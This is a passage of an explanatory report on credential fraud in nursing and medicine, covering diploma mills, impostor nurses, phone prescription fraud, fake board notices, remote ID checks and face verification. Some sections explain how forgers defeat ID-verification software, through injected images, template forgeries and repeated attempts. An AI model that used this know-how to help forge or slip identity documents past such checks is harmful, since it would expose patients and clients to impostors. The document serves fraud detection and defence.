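CGFNS checks paper records for watermarks, microprinting and ink that reacts to heat. Most of these features disappear in a photograph or ordinary scan, so an employer who accepts a picture of a diploma gives up the protection they provide.

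### Schools that sold diplomas

None of these precautions helps when the school itself falsifies its records. A federal investigation called Operation Nightingale found that three South Florida nursing schools had issued more than 7,600 false diplomas, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme Leads to Federal Convictions* (2023). Recruiters found people who wanted to become nurses, and school owners and employees supplied the false records, as Carleen Noreus did at the two schools described earlier.

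The three schools in the fraudulent nursing diploma scheme were real, and the Florida Board of Nursing had licensed at least two of them, according to the charging documents summarized in federal prosecutors' *Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme Leads to Federal Charges Against 25 Defendants*. At the third, Palm Beach School of Nursing, the registrar, Gail Russ, took part in the scheme and was sentenced to 78 months in prison, according to the same office's *Three defendants sentenced in fraudulent nursing diploma scheme*. A board that wanted to confirm a diploma would normally have asked the school's registrar.

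Buyers of fake nursing diplomas still had to pass the national examination. About 37% did, according to a New York Times figure cited in Catherman's *Think a fake nurse couldn’t be working in your hospital?*. That would be roughly 2,800 people. At Noreus's two schools, about 77% passed. The Miami Herald's *Nursing school operator pleads guilty to selling fake diplomas in South Florida* attributes many of those passes to coaching and the students' earlier nursing experience. The two percentages may also be based on different ways of counting passes.

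The examination therefore stopped many buyers, but it is a poor substitute for checking that they trained. Florida requires nursing programs to spend at least half of their curriculum on hands-on clinical training, and a written test can't replace that training. New York and California let candidates retake the examination as often as they like, with 45 days between attempts. Jennifer Mensik Kennedy, president of the American Nurses Association, told Catherman that the scores from repeated attempts show candidates what they need to study.

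Prosecutors alleged in court papers that a nurse with a false degree from a Noreus school contributed to a patient's death at a St. Louis hospital in 2023. They said she failed to properly care for the patient, who had an irregular heartbeat, and did not alert the doctor or charge nurse in time. The Miami Herald reported that she had studied at the school for a couple of months and then passed the examination. The judge limited what the jury could hear about the allegation, and Noreus's guilty plea to conspiracy does not settle whether it is true.

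The second phase of the investigation involved about 7,300 more diplomas, according to *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale*, from the same U.S. Attorney's Office. The state had once authorized the schools that issued them, too. A prosecutor estimated that buyers across both phases paid more than $220 million for 15,000 degrees, or nearly $15,000 each. Unlike people who buy from a forger, these buyers also got a school that would vouch for the document.

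Checking a school's approval dates would not have been enough either. CGFNS confirms that an institution's accreditation was valid while the applicant was enrolled, which is a sensible test for schools that have closed. But dates written by the school are not independent evidence against it. Fox News reported that Noreus admitted to backdating transcripts so that students seemed to have graduated before the state terminated her schools.

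The investigation began in 2019 with a tip from Maryland, and the FBI then ran an undercover operation. Records outside the schools' control might have exposed the fraud earlier. Nursing students do much of their clinical training in hospitals and clinics, which would have had no records of students who never came. A board could compare a sample of transcripts with the placement records at those sites, or question a school that graduates far more nurses than its clinical placements could train.

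### Matching the nurse as well as the number

An employer has to check that an applicant is the person who holds the license. Employers of nurses can search the state board's register or Nursys, a free national database that NCSBN runs with data from the boards. Catherman reports that employers can check whether a license number, a birth year and the last four digits of a Social Security number belong to the same nurse. Nursys also shows a nurse's licenses and disciplinary history in other states.

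An impostor who gives her own birth year and Social Security number is very unlikely to match the real nurse's record by chance. The last four digits of the number have 10,000 possible values, so even if one impostor in 30 shared the nurse's birth year, only about one in 300,000 would match on both. But comparing these details doesn't help if the employer searches for the license number alone, or if the impostor has the real nurse's details.

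Both weaknesses appear in the Texas alerts. In April 2024 a woman worked for three weeks at a children's home care agency in Houston, using the license number of a nurse with the same first and last name. Her date of birth, Social Security number and address matched no nurse in Texas. In February 2025 two El Paso facilities that had offered another woman jobs compared such details while checking her credentials, found that they did not match and told the board. She worked from February to May at a facility in Las Cruces, New Mexico, using the license numbers of several nurses with similar names.

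The Texas Board of Nursing's *Imposter Alerts* (2026) include a case that is harder to detect. A woman worked with children for a home care agency in Dallas between March and June 2025, using a nurse's name, license number, Social Security number, date of birth and other identification. A Nursys search would have returned a match. To detect her, the agency would have needed a reliable picture of the real nurse or an independent way to contact that nurse.

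Another applicant, in Fort Worth, falsified the license verification form and worked as a registered nurse for eight months. Employers often keep a printout of a register search in the personnel file, and they need to run the search themselves because an applicant can falsify the printout. A third woman sent documents to the board to try to get into a real nurse's online account and replace the nurse's contact details and license history with her own. The Kenyan impostor described earlier used much the same method. The board has referred all of these cases to prosecutors, and its descriptions of them do not mention AI.

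A nurse can also lose a license after being hired. One Houston nurse kept working for more than four months after Texas revoked her license in February 2025, because she did not tell her employer. With automatic license notifications, discussed later, the employer would have learned of the revocation without relying on her.

#### Autumn Bardisa

AdventHealth Palm Coast Parkway, a hospital in Florida, hired Autumn Bardisa in July 2023 as an advanced nurse technician under a registered nurse's supervision. She said she had finished nursing school but had not yet passed the examination, according to the Flagler County Sheriff's Office's *Palm Coast Woman Who Posed as Registered Nurse Sentenced to Probation* (2026). During the hiring process, she said she had since passed and gave the license number of a nurse also named Autumn. The hospital noticed that the surnames differed, which she explained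 by saying she had recently married, and still let her work.

The hospital asked Bardisa for her marriage license, which she never provided. In January 2025 it offered her a promotion, and a curious colleague looked up her license and found only an expired nursing assistant certificate. By then she had helped care for 4,486 people in about seven months. The real nurse worked for the same hospital group at a different site, so the employer could have checked with her.

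Bardisa pleaded no contest in April 2026 to unlicensed practice and fraudulent use of identification. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave her five years' probation. As part of the plea agreement, she gave up her own nursing license, which she had earned after her arrest. The sheriff's account does not mention AI, and she would not have needed it for her explanation about a wedding.

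The hospital had asked for the right document but did not make the job conditional on receiving it. Mensik Kennedy told Catherman that a shortage of nurses pressures employers to hire quickly. She also said that most states fingerprint new nurses for criminal background checks, but most facilities do not check fingerprints before hiring. Boards in those states have already collected evidence that could confirm whether a license belongs to the person presenting it, but employers seldom use it.

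#### The National Practitioner Data Bank

When a doctor applies for permission to treat patients at a hospital, known as privileges, the hospital must also search the National Practitioner Data Bank, and it must repeat the search every two years. This federal data bank, which the public cannot search, collects reports on malpractice payments, licensing discipline and restrictions on hospital privileges.

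The Data Bank helps expose a doctor who moves to another state and hides a bad record. It does much less to expose an impostor, because a search under a stolen name returns the real doctor's history, and an impostor has every reason to choose a doctor with no reports.

### Prescriptions by telephone

Pharmacists deal with doctors at a greater distance and in much less time. In August 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Rodney Greer, whom agents had arrested in Chicago in June. He is accused of impersonating doctors to get prescription drugs for people who paid him, according to HHS-OIG's *Illinois Man Charged With Scheme To Impersonate Doctors And Make False Statements* (2026). Greer is presumed innocent.

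Greer allegedly relied on national provider identifiers (NPIs), the ten-digit numbers that the US government assigns to health care providers and publishes in a free online directory. Prosecutors say he kept handwritten lists of license information for 60 physicians in 19 states. They also say he called about 261 pharmacies 3,329 times between January 2023 and March 2026, according to Medical Economics' *Man charged with impersonating doctors to obtain GLP-1 drugs* (2026).

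GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, can be expensive, and insurers often require a doctor to justify them before paying. Greer allegedly also used the physicians' names and NPIs to get insurers' approval. Prosecutors say the scheme yielded hundreds of thousands of dollars in health plan benefits, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Chicago man charged with stealing physicians’ identities to fraudulently obtain GLP-1 drugs*.

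If the allegations are true, pharmacies and insurers treated an NPI, which is public, as proof of identity. Like a bar number, an NPI shows only which professional the caller claims to be.

Calling the physician's office back would have been a much better check, but pharmacies don't do this routinely, probably because it would also take time on thousands of genuine calls. Electronic prescribing credentials, discussed later, can require the doctor to prove control of something that isn't public.

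Other prosecutions allege similar misuse of real practitioners' identities. *Two Men Charged In HIV Medication Fraud And Identity Theft Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) describes a complaint accusing two men of having fraudulent prescriptions for costly drugs issued in real practitioners' names. In Brooklyn, prosecutors allege that an unlicensed man treated patients for more than eight years. He had trained in medicine abroad, according to *New York man posed as physician for 8 years without a license* (Becker's ASC Review). Claims allegedly went to Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, under a licensed physician's name and number, so a payer who saw only the claims would have found a valid provider on each one.

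### Forged notices from the board

License holders also have to check credentials, because criminals impersonate the boards that regulate them. On July 22, 2025, a man phoned Katie Kuehner, a doctor in Des Moines, and said he was an investigator for the Iowa Board of Medicine. He gave a badge number and told her that agents had linked drugs seized at the Mexican border to her license and NPI. He said her license was suspended, her bank accounts were frozen and the FBI had a warrant for her arrest.

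He sent her to a UPS store to collect faxed documents. The first was a suspension notice with official-looking seals and letterhead, signed in the name of the board's chair. The second, supposedly from the Department of Justice, demanded a refundable "federal bond" of $19,747 by international wire transfer. The caller said she would face arrest unless the department received paperwork within 20 to 30 minutes, and claimed that a privacy law barred her from telling anyone.

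Kuehner lived a few minutes from the board's office, so she drove there. When she told the caller where she was, he shouted at her to leave. The board's staff soon confirmed that it was a scam. Her account does not mention AI, and a confident caller with a word processor could have done everything she describes.

In this fraud, the doctor was the relying party and needed to verify the supposed investigator. Public license details helped the caller sound convincing, as they help scammers who pose as lawyers. Kuehner could have looked up her own license, but an active status would not have ruled out a suspension, since one issued that day might not have reached the register yet.

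Contacting the board was the better check, and doctors who live farther away can call the number on its website. Caller ID is easy to fake, so it can't replace that call. The Iowa board asks doctors to call whenever they doubt a notice. It says it never sends official documents to a third-party location such as a UPS store, and that nobody who is legitimately owed money will demand it within hours. The order to keep quiet was another strong clue, since it was mainly meant to stop her from contacting the board.

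### Which steps AI makes cheaper

None of these frauds required generative AI. The nursing schools sold authentic documents with false contents, the impostor nurses mostly used real license numbers, and the Greer indictment describes handwritten lists and a telephone. AI is more obviously involved in deepfake advertisements that use doctors' likenesses, which a later section covers.

AI makes several steps of this fraud easier. A forged transcript needs plausible course names, credit hours and dates that agree with the application. Evaluators look for inconsistencies among these details, and text generators can help a forger avoid them. They can also write a fake reply from a dean to a board's question, or a fake suspension notice from a regulator. Synthetic voices could let one caller sound like many different doctors, which would make repeated calls to the same pharmacy less suspicious.

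AI helps a forger most when the person checking judges by how something looks or sounds, as when an employer reads a scanned diploma or a pharmacist listens to a voice. It helps much less when the person checking chooses whom to ask, because generating an email does not give the forger an account on a vetted portal. A registrar willing to sell diplomas has little use for AI, because the licensing board will believe the school anyway.

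Almost no research has examined how often AI is used in credential fraud. Herckis and Tse searched five databases for studies published before June 2025 and reviewed 438 titles and abstracts. They found no empirical research on the use of AI to commit or detect nursing credential fraud, though they expect AI to become a common tool for committing it. Case files may not provide this information either, because once a school tells a board that a transcript is false, the board doesn't need to find out which software produced it.

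## Checking a government ID from a picture

A register entry helps an employer or client only if the applicant is the person it names. Leticia Gallarzo took over the identity of a nurse licensed in Michigan and made false identification documents to go with the stolen license. Banks, online services and remote employers often ask for a picture of a driver's license or passport, which gives them much less to examine than the document itself would.

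### What a picture leaves out

The REAL ID Act sets minimum standards for the driver's licenses that US federal agencies accept. A license must show the holder's date of birth, gender, photo, address, signature and license number. It must also have machine-readable data and security features against tampering and copying, according to FedLexGraph's copy of the law, *CHAPTER 303*. The machine-readable data is usually in a barcode on the back that repeats the main printed details. Passports have lines of letters and digits below the photo, called the machine-readable zone, and most also contain a chip.

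Many security features come from how the issuer makes the document. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) mentions secure paper, polycarbonate plastic, laser-engraved portraits and iridescent inks that glitter in fine grains under ordinary light. An examiner holding the document can test most of these, but a single phone photo preserves few of them.

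| Feature | With the document in hand | In one phone photo |
|---|---|---|
| Printed details, portrait and signature | Readable | Readable if the photo is sharp |
| Barcode or machine-readable zone | Readable | Readable if the photo shows the right side |
| Microprinting | Readable with a magnifier | Often lost to blur or compression |
| Hologram or color-shifting ink | Changes as the examiner tilts the card | Frozen at one angle |
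| Raised letters and card material | The examiner can feel them | Lost |
| Ultraviolet ink | Glows under a special lamp | Lost |
| Chip | A reader can check the issuer's signature | Lost |

The relying party can ask for better evidence. A flatbed scan keeps microprinting and fine background patterns, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on forged IDs (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore suggests asking applicants to film the document while tilting it, because a real hologram changes with the angle. Reading a passport's chip provides stronger evidence than a scan or video, and a later section explains how the chip's signature works.

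### What the software checks

An automated check starts with a picture of the ID. Some services let applicants upload an existing file, while others open the phone's camera and take the picture themselves. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require live capture and a test that the physical document is present. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes identity standards, calls the presence of the original physical document "document liveness" in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026). Software can test for it by looking for moiré, the wavy interference that appears when a camera photographs a screen, or for the dot patterns a printer leaves.

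The software then identifies the document type, including the country or state and the design version. These determine where each field should be and which security features should be present. A mistake here affects every later check. For example, a genuine new license can look wrong when compared with last year's template.

Next, the software reads the printed text, decodes the barcode or machine-readable zone, and compares the two, as NIST requires. If the printed birth year is 1990 and the barcode contains 1980, someone may have altered one of them. Passport lines also contain check digits, which the software recalculates to catch misread characters and careless edits. The formula is public, so correct check digits don't prove that a government produced the passport.

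Comparing the printed text with the barcode works best against someone who edits a genuine license but forgets to change the barcode on the back. It is much weaker against a forger who fills in every field from the same data, because the fields will then match. Anyone can create an unsigned barcode, just as anyone can print a name.

Tampering analysis looks for parts of the picture that do not belong together. A pasted portrait may have different image noise from the card around it, and replacement text may have the wrong font, spacing or edges. The FIDO Alliance distinguishes tampering, which alters a genuine document, from counterfeiting, which imitates the whole document. A counterfeit has no genuine region to compare with an altered one, so the software has to check it against the known features of real documents of that type.

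Comparing many applications can expose forgeries that look acceptable one at a time. Das and colleagues describe a system by Li and others that grouped 20,448 Canadian IDs by visual similarity and found 276 cases of fraud. Existing detectors had missed 222 of them, or about 80%. That figure covers only frauds that the grouping exposed, so it isn't the detectors' overall miss rate. The result suggests that forgers who reuse a production method leave a pattern visible to a service with many customers but not to a single hospital or law firm.

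### Comparing the details with the issuer's records

None of these steps checks the ID against the issuer's records. For American licenses, a service from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) can do this. A business or government agency submits the details on a license, and the service compares them with the issuing agency's data and returns a flag for each detail, according to AAMVA's *Driver's License Data Verification (DLDV) Service*. NIST gives the service as an example of an authoritative source, meaning one with direct access to issuers' records.

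Incode, a company that sells identity checks, says in its documentation, *United States*, that its service compares the license number, name, birth date, issue date, gender and address. Incode labels the service "Data only" and does not list the photo among the fields. The service can therefore expose an invented person or a made-up license number, but every field can match if a forger puts their own photo on a card with a real person's details.

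Bar registers and nursing databases have the same weakness, so adding this check to a license search does not fix it. A hospital that gets a match from both still needs a picture from the issuer or other evidence to link the records to the applicant.

The service also covers only 44 jurisdictions, with about 73% of the US population, according to Ping Identity, another vendor. Pennsylvania requires the license holder's written consent, and New York charges a much higher fee. A forger can choose a state that the relying party can't check or doesn't pay to check. The service checks only driver's licenses, permits and state ID cards, so an applicant can avoid it by offering a passport. A hospital that relies on the service needs an equally strong check for everyone the service does not cover.

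As with a bar register, a mismatched address may mean only that the person has moved. The separate flags let a verifier ask about a failed address when the name, number and birth date match, and reserve refusal for problems such as a license number that does not exist.

### Two ways to get a forgery into the system

In a presentation attack, someone puts a forged document in front of a real camera. The forgery may be a printed card, a genuine card with an altered portrait, or an image on another screen. The camera records the physical object in front of it, so printing dots, glare and the texture of the wrong plastic can reveal the forgery.

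An injection attack replaces the camera's picture with a false one. In the simplest case, the attacker sends a forged image through an ordinary upload page. In more complex cases, software on the attacker's device presents the false image as live video. The image may never have been printed or photographed from a screen, in which case it has no paper texture or screen interference for a detector to find.

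NIST requires services to look for signs that the picture did not come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera or software imitating a phone. It also requires a protected connection between the device and the service. Encryption stops outsiders from changing the picture on the way, but it doesn't stop an applicant who controls the phone from inserting a false picture before encryption. NIST says live capture makes this harder but cannot prevent every case.

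Research on injected images gives little reason for confidence in detection. Das and colleagues describe the 2025 DeepID challenge, in which 26 teams tried to detect digital changes to ID images. The organizers tested entries on specially made cards and on a private collection of 20,000 real documents. Two existing forgery detectors had average error rates of roughly 37% to 58% on swapped portraits, where guessing would give 50%. Successful teams improved on these tools, but none could reliably locate small text changes carefully blended into the background.

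### Measuring the mistakes

A document check can accept a forgery or reject a genuine document. Researchers measure these mistakes with two rates. APCER, short for attack presentation classification error rate, covers forgeries, and BPCER, its "bona fide" counterpart, covers genuine documents:

APCER = forged documents accepted as genuine ÷ all forged documents presented

BPCER = genuine documents rejected as forged ÷ all genuine documents presented

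If a system accepts 20 of 100 forgeries and rejects 30 of 1,000 genuine licenses, its APCER is 20% and its BPCER is 3%. NIST uses similar measures for document checks, the document false acceptance rate and the document false rejection rate, and limits each to 10%.

Most systems give each document a score, and the operator chooses the score needed to pass. A stricter threshold lowers the APCER but raises the BPCER, because it also rejects more genuine documents. Software that rejected every document would have an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%. Either rate therefore means little without the other, measured at the same threshold.

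### Testing detectors on forged cards

Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models on documents that were new to the models. Four were general-purpose systems from OpenAI and Google, and the other five were forgery detectors or image models adapted for the task. The researchers rebuilt card layouts from public reference images, used generative tools to replace the text and portraits, and printed 140 cards on PVC plastic. They photographed each card with four devices to produce 560 attack images, then added 136 images of genuine documents.

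| Model | APCER at default threshold | BPCER at default threshold | BPCER when APCER is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.29% | 17.65% | 73.04% |
| Sunlight, a DeepID contest entry | 25.00% | 61.76% | 94.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.71% | 2.94% | 100.00% |
| GPT-5 | 37.14% | 5.88% | 78.24% |

The paper's abstract reports an APCER above 25% even for the strongest models, though the lowest figure is slightly under that. The last column shows that if any of these models were set to let through only one forgery in 100, it would reject at least 73% of genuine documents. The remaining five models did no better at that setting.

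The exact percentages deserve some caution. Four pictures of the same card are not independent tests, and 136 genuine images are too few to measure a low rejection rate precisely. GPT-5 Mini rejected none of them, but Das and colleagues calculate that its true rejection rate could be as high as about 2.7%. They also report attack scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini that are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

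The test is better evidence about public models than about paid services. Companies that check IDs can train on large private collections of real documents, while privacy law keeps most such documents out of public research. In earlier contests, systems trained on private data did much better than those trained on public data. The general-purpose models that Das and colleagues tested in June 2026 date from 2025, so newer ones may perform better. On the other hand, the attackers in this test used printed cards, which leave more physical traces than injected versions of the same images would.

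### Can image generators make a convincing ID?

Vinogradov reaches a more reassuring conclusion after trying to produce forgeries. He asked several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux-2, Qwen-Edit and Nano-Banana-Pro, to create documents from scratch, place a clean template in a realistic scene, replace portraits and add text. He then examined the results as a document examiner would.

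The generators reproduced layouts and colors well enough to look plausible at a glance. Up close, fine security patterns turned into smooth gradients and small letters changed shape. Portraits meant to look laser-engraved looked like ordinary grayscale photos. Changing a portrait sometimes altered text and background patterns elsewhere on the card, even when Vinogradov's prompt limited the edit to one area. He concludes that generators used without further work pose a limited threat of producing fully authentic-looking forgeries where a check includes material and texture analysis.

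The argument depends mostly on that condition. His study is qualitative, with selected examples and no error rates, and he did not submit the images to a working verification service. The study shows what a trained examiner can find in a good image, but not how often a bank's software or a hospital's hiring clerk would find it.

Low-quality pictures weaken the conclusion further, as Vinogradov acknowledges. Microprinting can expose a forgery only if the picture is sharp enough to show microprinting on a genuine card. If a service accepts a blurry, compressed upload, real and forged cards may look equally smooth. A relying party can reject pictures below a minimum quality, but this will also turn away genuine applicants with poor cameras or worn cards.

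The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vinogradov judged whether generators could copy a document's fine physical detail, while Das and colleagues measured whether software detected errors in that detail. A forgery can fail an expert's inspection and still pass an automated check. A better test, which neither paper included, would show the same forged and genuine cards to trained examiners and commercial software at several image resolutions.

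Das and colleagues also tested how well image models replace text on an ID, in 200 attempts across three scripts. The models formed characters correctly in 98% of English fields, but only 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali ones. Malformed characters are a useful warning on an ID that includes Chinese or Bengali, at least until the models improve, but they will seldom help with an American driver's license.

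### OnlyFake

Forgers can also avoid using a generator to draw the whole document. In February 2026, Yurii Nazarenko pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents through the website OnlyFake. The site sold pictures of driver's licenses for all 50 states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

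The website OnlyFake sold digital images of IDs, which customers could submit to the many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that accepted scans or photos. Customers could choose an image that looked like a scan or like a photo of a document lying on a table, and they could buy up to 1,000 at a time. Prosecutors say people generated at least about 10,000 documents on the site between 2021 and 2024.

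In February 2024 the journalist Joseph Cox bought a picture of a fake British passport from the site and used it to pass an identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX on the first try, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. This shows that a forgery from the site could pass a real company's check, though one success doesn't show how often. Undercover FBI agents later bought five documents.

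The documents cost $15 each, according to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026). At that price, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000, but Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site, the equivalent of 80,000 documents. Prosecutors' figure of 10,000 is a minimum, so the site may have produced many more. Some of the difference may also come from higher prices or a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency he received.

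Accounts differ on how much AI the site used. The prosecutors' announcement never mentions AI. Das and colleagues call the documents AI-generated, and Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* calls the website AI-driven. OnlyFake itself advertised "neural networks". Vinogradov doubted that the site relied mainly on them, and suggested that it filled in prepared templates and used AI, if at all, for portraits, signatures or blending.

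Nazarenko told Cox that he first edited documents by hand in Photoshop, sometimes spending a week on one, and then made templates. He said he built a website that filled the templates with customers' details automatically, and added generative AI when it became widely available. His account suggests a mixture of AI and other methods, but how much of the work AI did remains unknown.

Automation matters more to a relying party than whether a forgery is labeled AI-generated. A template can preserve details that a generator would smooth away, and it can put the same name and birth date in every field where they belong. Software that looks only for signs of AI generation could miss a forgery made largely with conventional image editing. Law360 reports that the judge decided the year Nazarenko had already spent in custody was sufficient punishment.

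### How commercial systems performed

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial systems, which are closer to what a bank or employer would buy. In an earlier round, it tested 12 document checks on several smartphones. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, performance varied with the phone and the state that issued the license, and the department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. NIST adopted that limit. Homeland Security did not publish detailed results for the document checks, so outsiders could not tell how many met the limit.

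In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems on licenses from Maryland and California, along with forgeries that its investigators had helped supply. Five accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine licenses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

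Microblink had the best overall result, accepting 0.88% of forgeries and rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents. Incode rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode's false acceptance rate was above NIST's limit.

Another system, which Homeland Security did not name, rejected more than 97% of genuine licenses and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. A forgery was more than three times as likely as a genuine license to pass, so a pass was evidence of fraud. A relying party could not discover this from the system's overall rejection rate alone.

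Microblink's result shows that software can do far better than the public models in Das and colleagues' test. But the two tests used different documents and forgeries, so the gap between their percentages does not measure how much better commercial software is. Results on licenses from two states also do not show how the same system would treat a worn license from a third state or a foreign passport. Biometric Update's accounts do not mention AI-generated forgeries, so they do not show how the systems would handle them.

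Errors add up when a service combines several checks. In an earlier demonstration, Homeland Security evaluated 3,024 combinations of document validation, face matching and tests for fake faces. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. Three independent checks that each passed 77% of genuine users would together pass about 46% (0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77). SAIC sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need them, but the figures come from the government's evaluation.

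### What the rates mean for 10,000 applicants

Forgeries are usually rare among applications, so even a fairly low BPCER can affect more people than the fraud does. Suppose 10,000 people apply for accounts, 100 of them with forged IDs. The service's software has an APCER of 25%, close to the best figures in Das and colleagues' test, and an assumed BPCER of 5%.

The software catches 75 of the 100 forgeries, but it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 genuine applicants, or 495 people. Only 75 of the 570 people it rejects, about 13%, used a forgery, so a rejected applicant is much more likely to be honest than not. Of the 9,430 people it accepts, 25 used a forgery, or about 0.27%, compared with 1% of all applicants.

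Other error rates give very different results for the same 10,000 people.

| Error rates used | Forgeries accepted | Genuine applicants rejected | Share of rejected applicants with forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above: APCER 25%, BPCER 5% | 25 | 495 | 13% |
| NIST's limits: 10% and 10% | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| GPT-5 at a strict threshold: 1% and 78.24% | 1 | 7,746 | 1% |
| Incode in the 2025 test: 13.79% and 0.6% | 14 | 59 | 59% |
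| Microblink in the 2025 test: 0.88% and 3.15% | 1 | 312 | 24% |

The right choice depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A service opening low-value accounts might prefer Incode's rates, because it can limit the damage from 14 forgeries and avoid delaying hundreds of customers. A hospital has more reason to prefer Microblink's, because one false identity could put an impostor on a ward, while a nurse whose genuine ID is rejected can usually bring the original to an interview.

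Forgers can also try more than once. If each forgery has a 25% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a system that catches one copy of a template may catch the next. Still, a site that sells documents in packages of 1,000 makes repeated attempts cheap. At Microblink's measured rate, about nine of those 1,000 would pass, unless the service noticed the repetition and blocked them.

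Rejected applicants need a second check that gives the service new information. NIST recommends that people review software's decisions, but a reviewer who sees only the same blurry picture has little more information than the software had. The service can distinguish a worn license from a forged one by asking for a video of the tilted card, comparing its details with the issuer's records or inspecting the original. At an assumed ten minutes each, reviewing the 570 rejections in the first example would take 95 hours and would not catch the 25 accepted forgeries.

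## Matching a face to a name: headshots, selfies and live video

Someone who uploads a picture of a genuine driver's license may have found or stolen the card. To link the person to the license remotely, a relying party usually checks the person's face.

Relying parties use faces in three ways. They look at a headshot on a website or profile, with nothing to compare it to. They compare the photo on an ID with a selfie to check whether both show the same person. They also test whether a live person is in front of the camera, without identifying that person. Seeing a lawyer smile and nod on a video call is weak evidence that someone is there, and it doesn't connect the face to the name on the license. A client may still feel that all three checks have succeeded.

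### Headshots

On a website, only the caption connects a headshot to a name, and whoever built the site wrote the caption. An impostor can put a real lawyer's name under a generated face, a stranger's photo or a copied picture of the lawyer, as some of the impostors described earlier did. A headshot therefore does not prove that the person is licensed. It could still help expose a fraud if people could recognize generated faces, but experiments testing whether they can do so have had very different results.

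In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Kramer, Jones and colleagues gave ChatGPT 96 real photographs and had it create a fictional person to match each one. They showed 110 people a mixture of real and generated faces, one at a time. The participants classified 43% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Based on a statistical model of their answers, the chance of classifying a face correctly was 20% for a generated face and 62% for a real one. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found an average accuracy of 54%, and participants had to average more than ten seconds per picture to do meaningfully better than chance.

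People who are unusually good with faces are better at spotting generated ones, especially after training. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested super-recognizers, people who score far above average at remembering and matching faces, on faces generated by StyleGAN3, an older kind of generator. Untrained super-recognizers spotted 41% of the generated faces, while two groups of ordinary participants spotted 30% and 31%.

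Before the test, other volunteers took about five minutes of training, which covered flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline and included ten practice faces with feedback. Trained super-recognizers spotted 64% of the generated faces, and trained ordinary participants spotted 51%. But people can score well on generated faces by calling many real ones fake. After allowing for this, Gray and colleagues found that the trained ordinary participants had only risen from below chance to about chance. Only the trained super-recognizers could reliably tell generated faces from real ones.

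*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found much better performance. Its 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits, some real and the rest generated by ChatGPT or Google's Imagen 3, and averaged 85.2% accuracy. People on computers did 3.65 percentage points better than people on phones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy also fell with age, from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties.

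The gap between 43% and 85% is surprising because both teams used ChatGPT and took their real photos from the same public collection. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the color, brightness and blur of each generated picture to match its real counterpart, which may partly explain the gap. Many of Kim and Kim's participants relied on texture or a painting-like look, and such adjustments could weaken those cues. Kim and Kim also gave participants four practice portraits with feedback, which may have helped them. An impostor can make the same color, brightness and blur adjustments in any photo editor, so the lower figure is safer for a client to assume.

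AI models can now beat people at this task. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models the same kind of test, and in July 2026 OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 recognized all 132 generated portraits but also labeled 22.7% of the real ones as AI-generated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lawyers' profile photos are generated. A detector with those rates would flag all 50, along with about 216 real photos. Some of the 50 might belong to licensed lawyers who wanted a cheap portrait. When Kim and colleagues changed the labeled examples they showed the models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once, although some of that was random variation.

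A reverse image search looks for other copies of a picture online. It works well on a stolen headshot, because the original is usually still on someone's website or social media page, often under another name. A newly generated face has no original. ChatGPT reused no part of the photographs that Kramer and colleagues gave it, so a search would not have found a source picture. A search may later find a generated face if scammers post it on several sites. A search with no results doesn't show whether a photo is real, since a generated face may be new and a real lawyer may have posted a photo only once.

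### Comparing a selfie with an ID

Face-matching software finds the face in each picture, crops it and straightens it. A neural network then converts each face into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its developers have trained it to produce similar vectors for two pictures of the same person and different ones for two different people. The software can compare vectors a and b by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

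similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. As in a document check, the operator sets the threshold for a match. In an invented example, a nurse's selfie scores 0.70 against her own license photo, and her sister's selfie scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.50 would accept the nurse and reject her sister. Lowering it to 0.40 would let the sister use the license, and raising it to 0.75 would reject the nurse.

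Two rates describe these mistakes:

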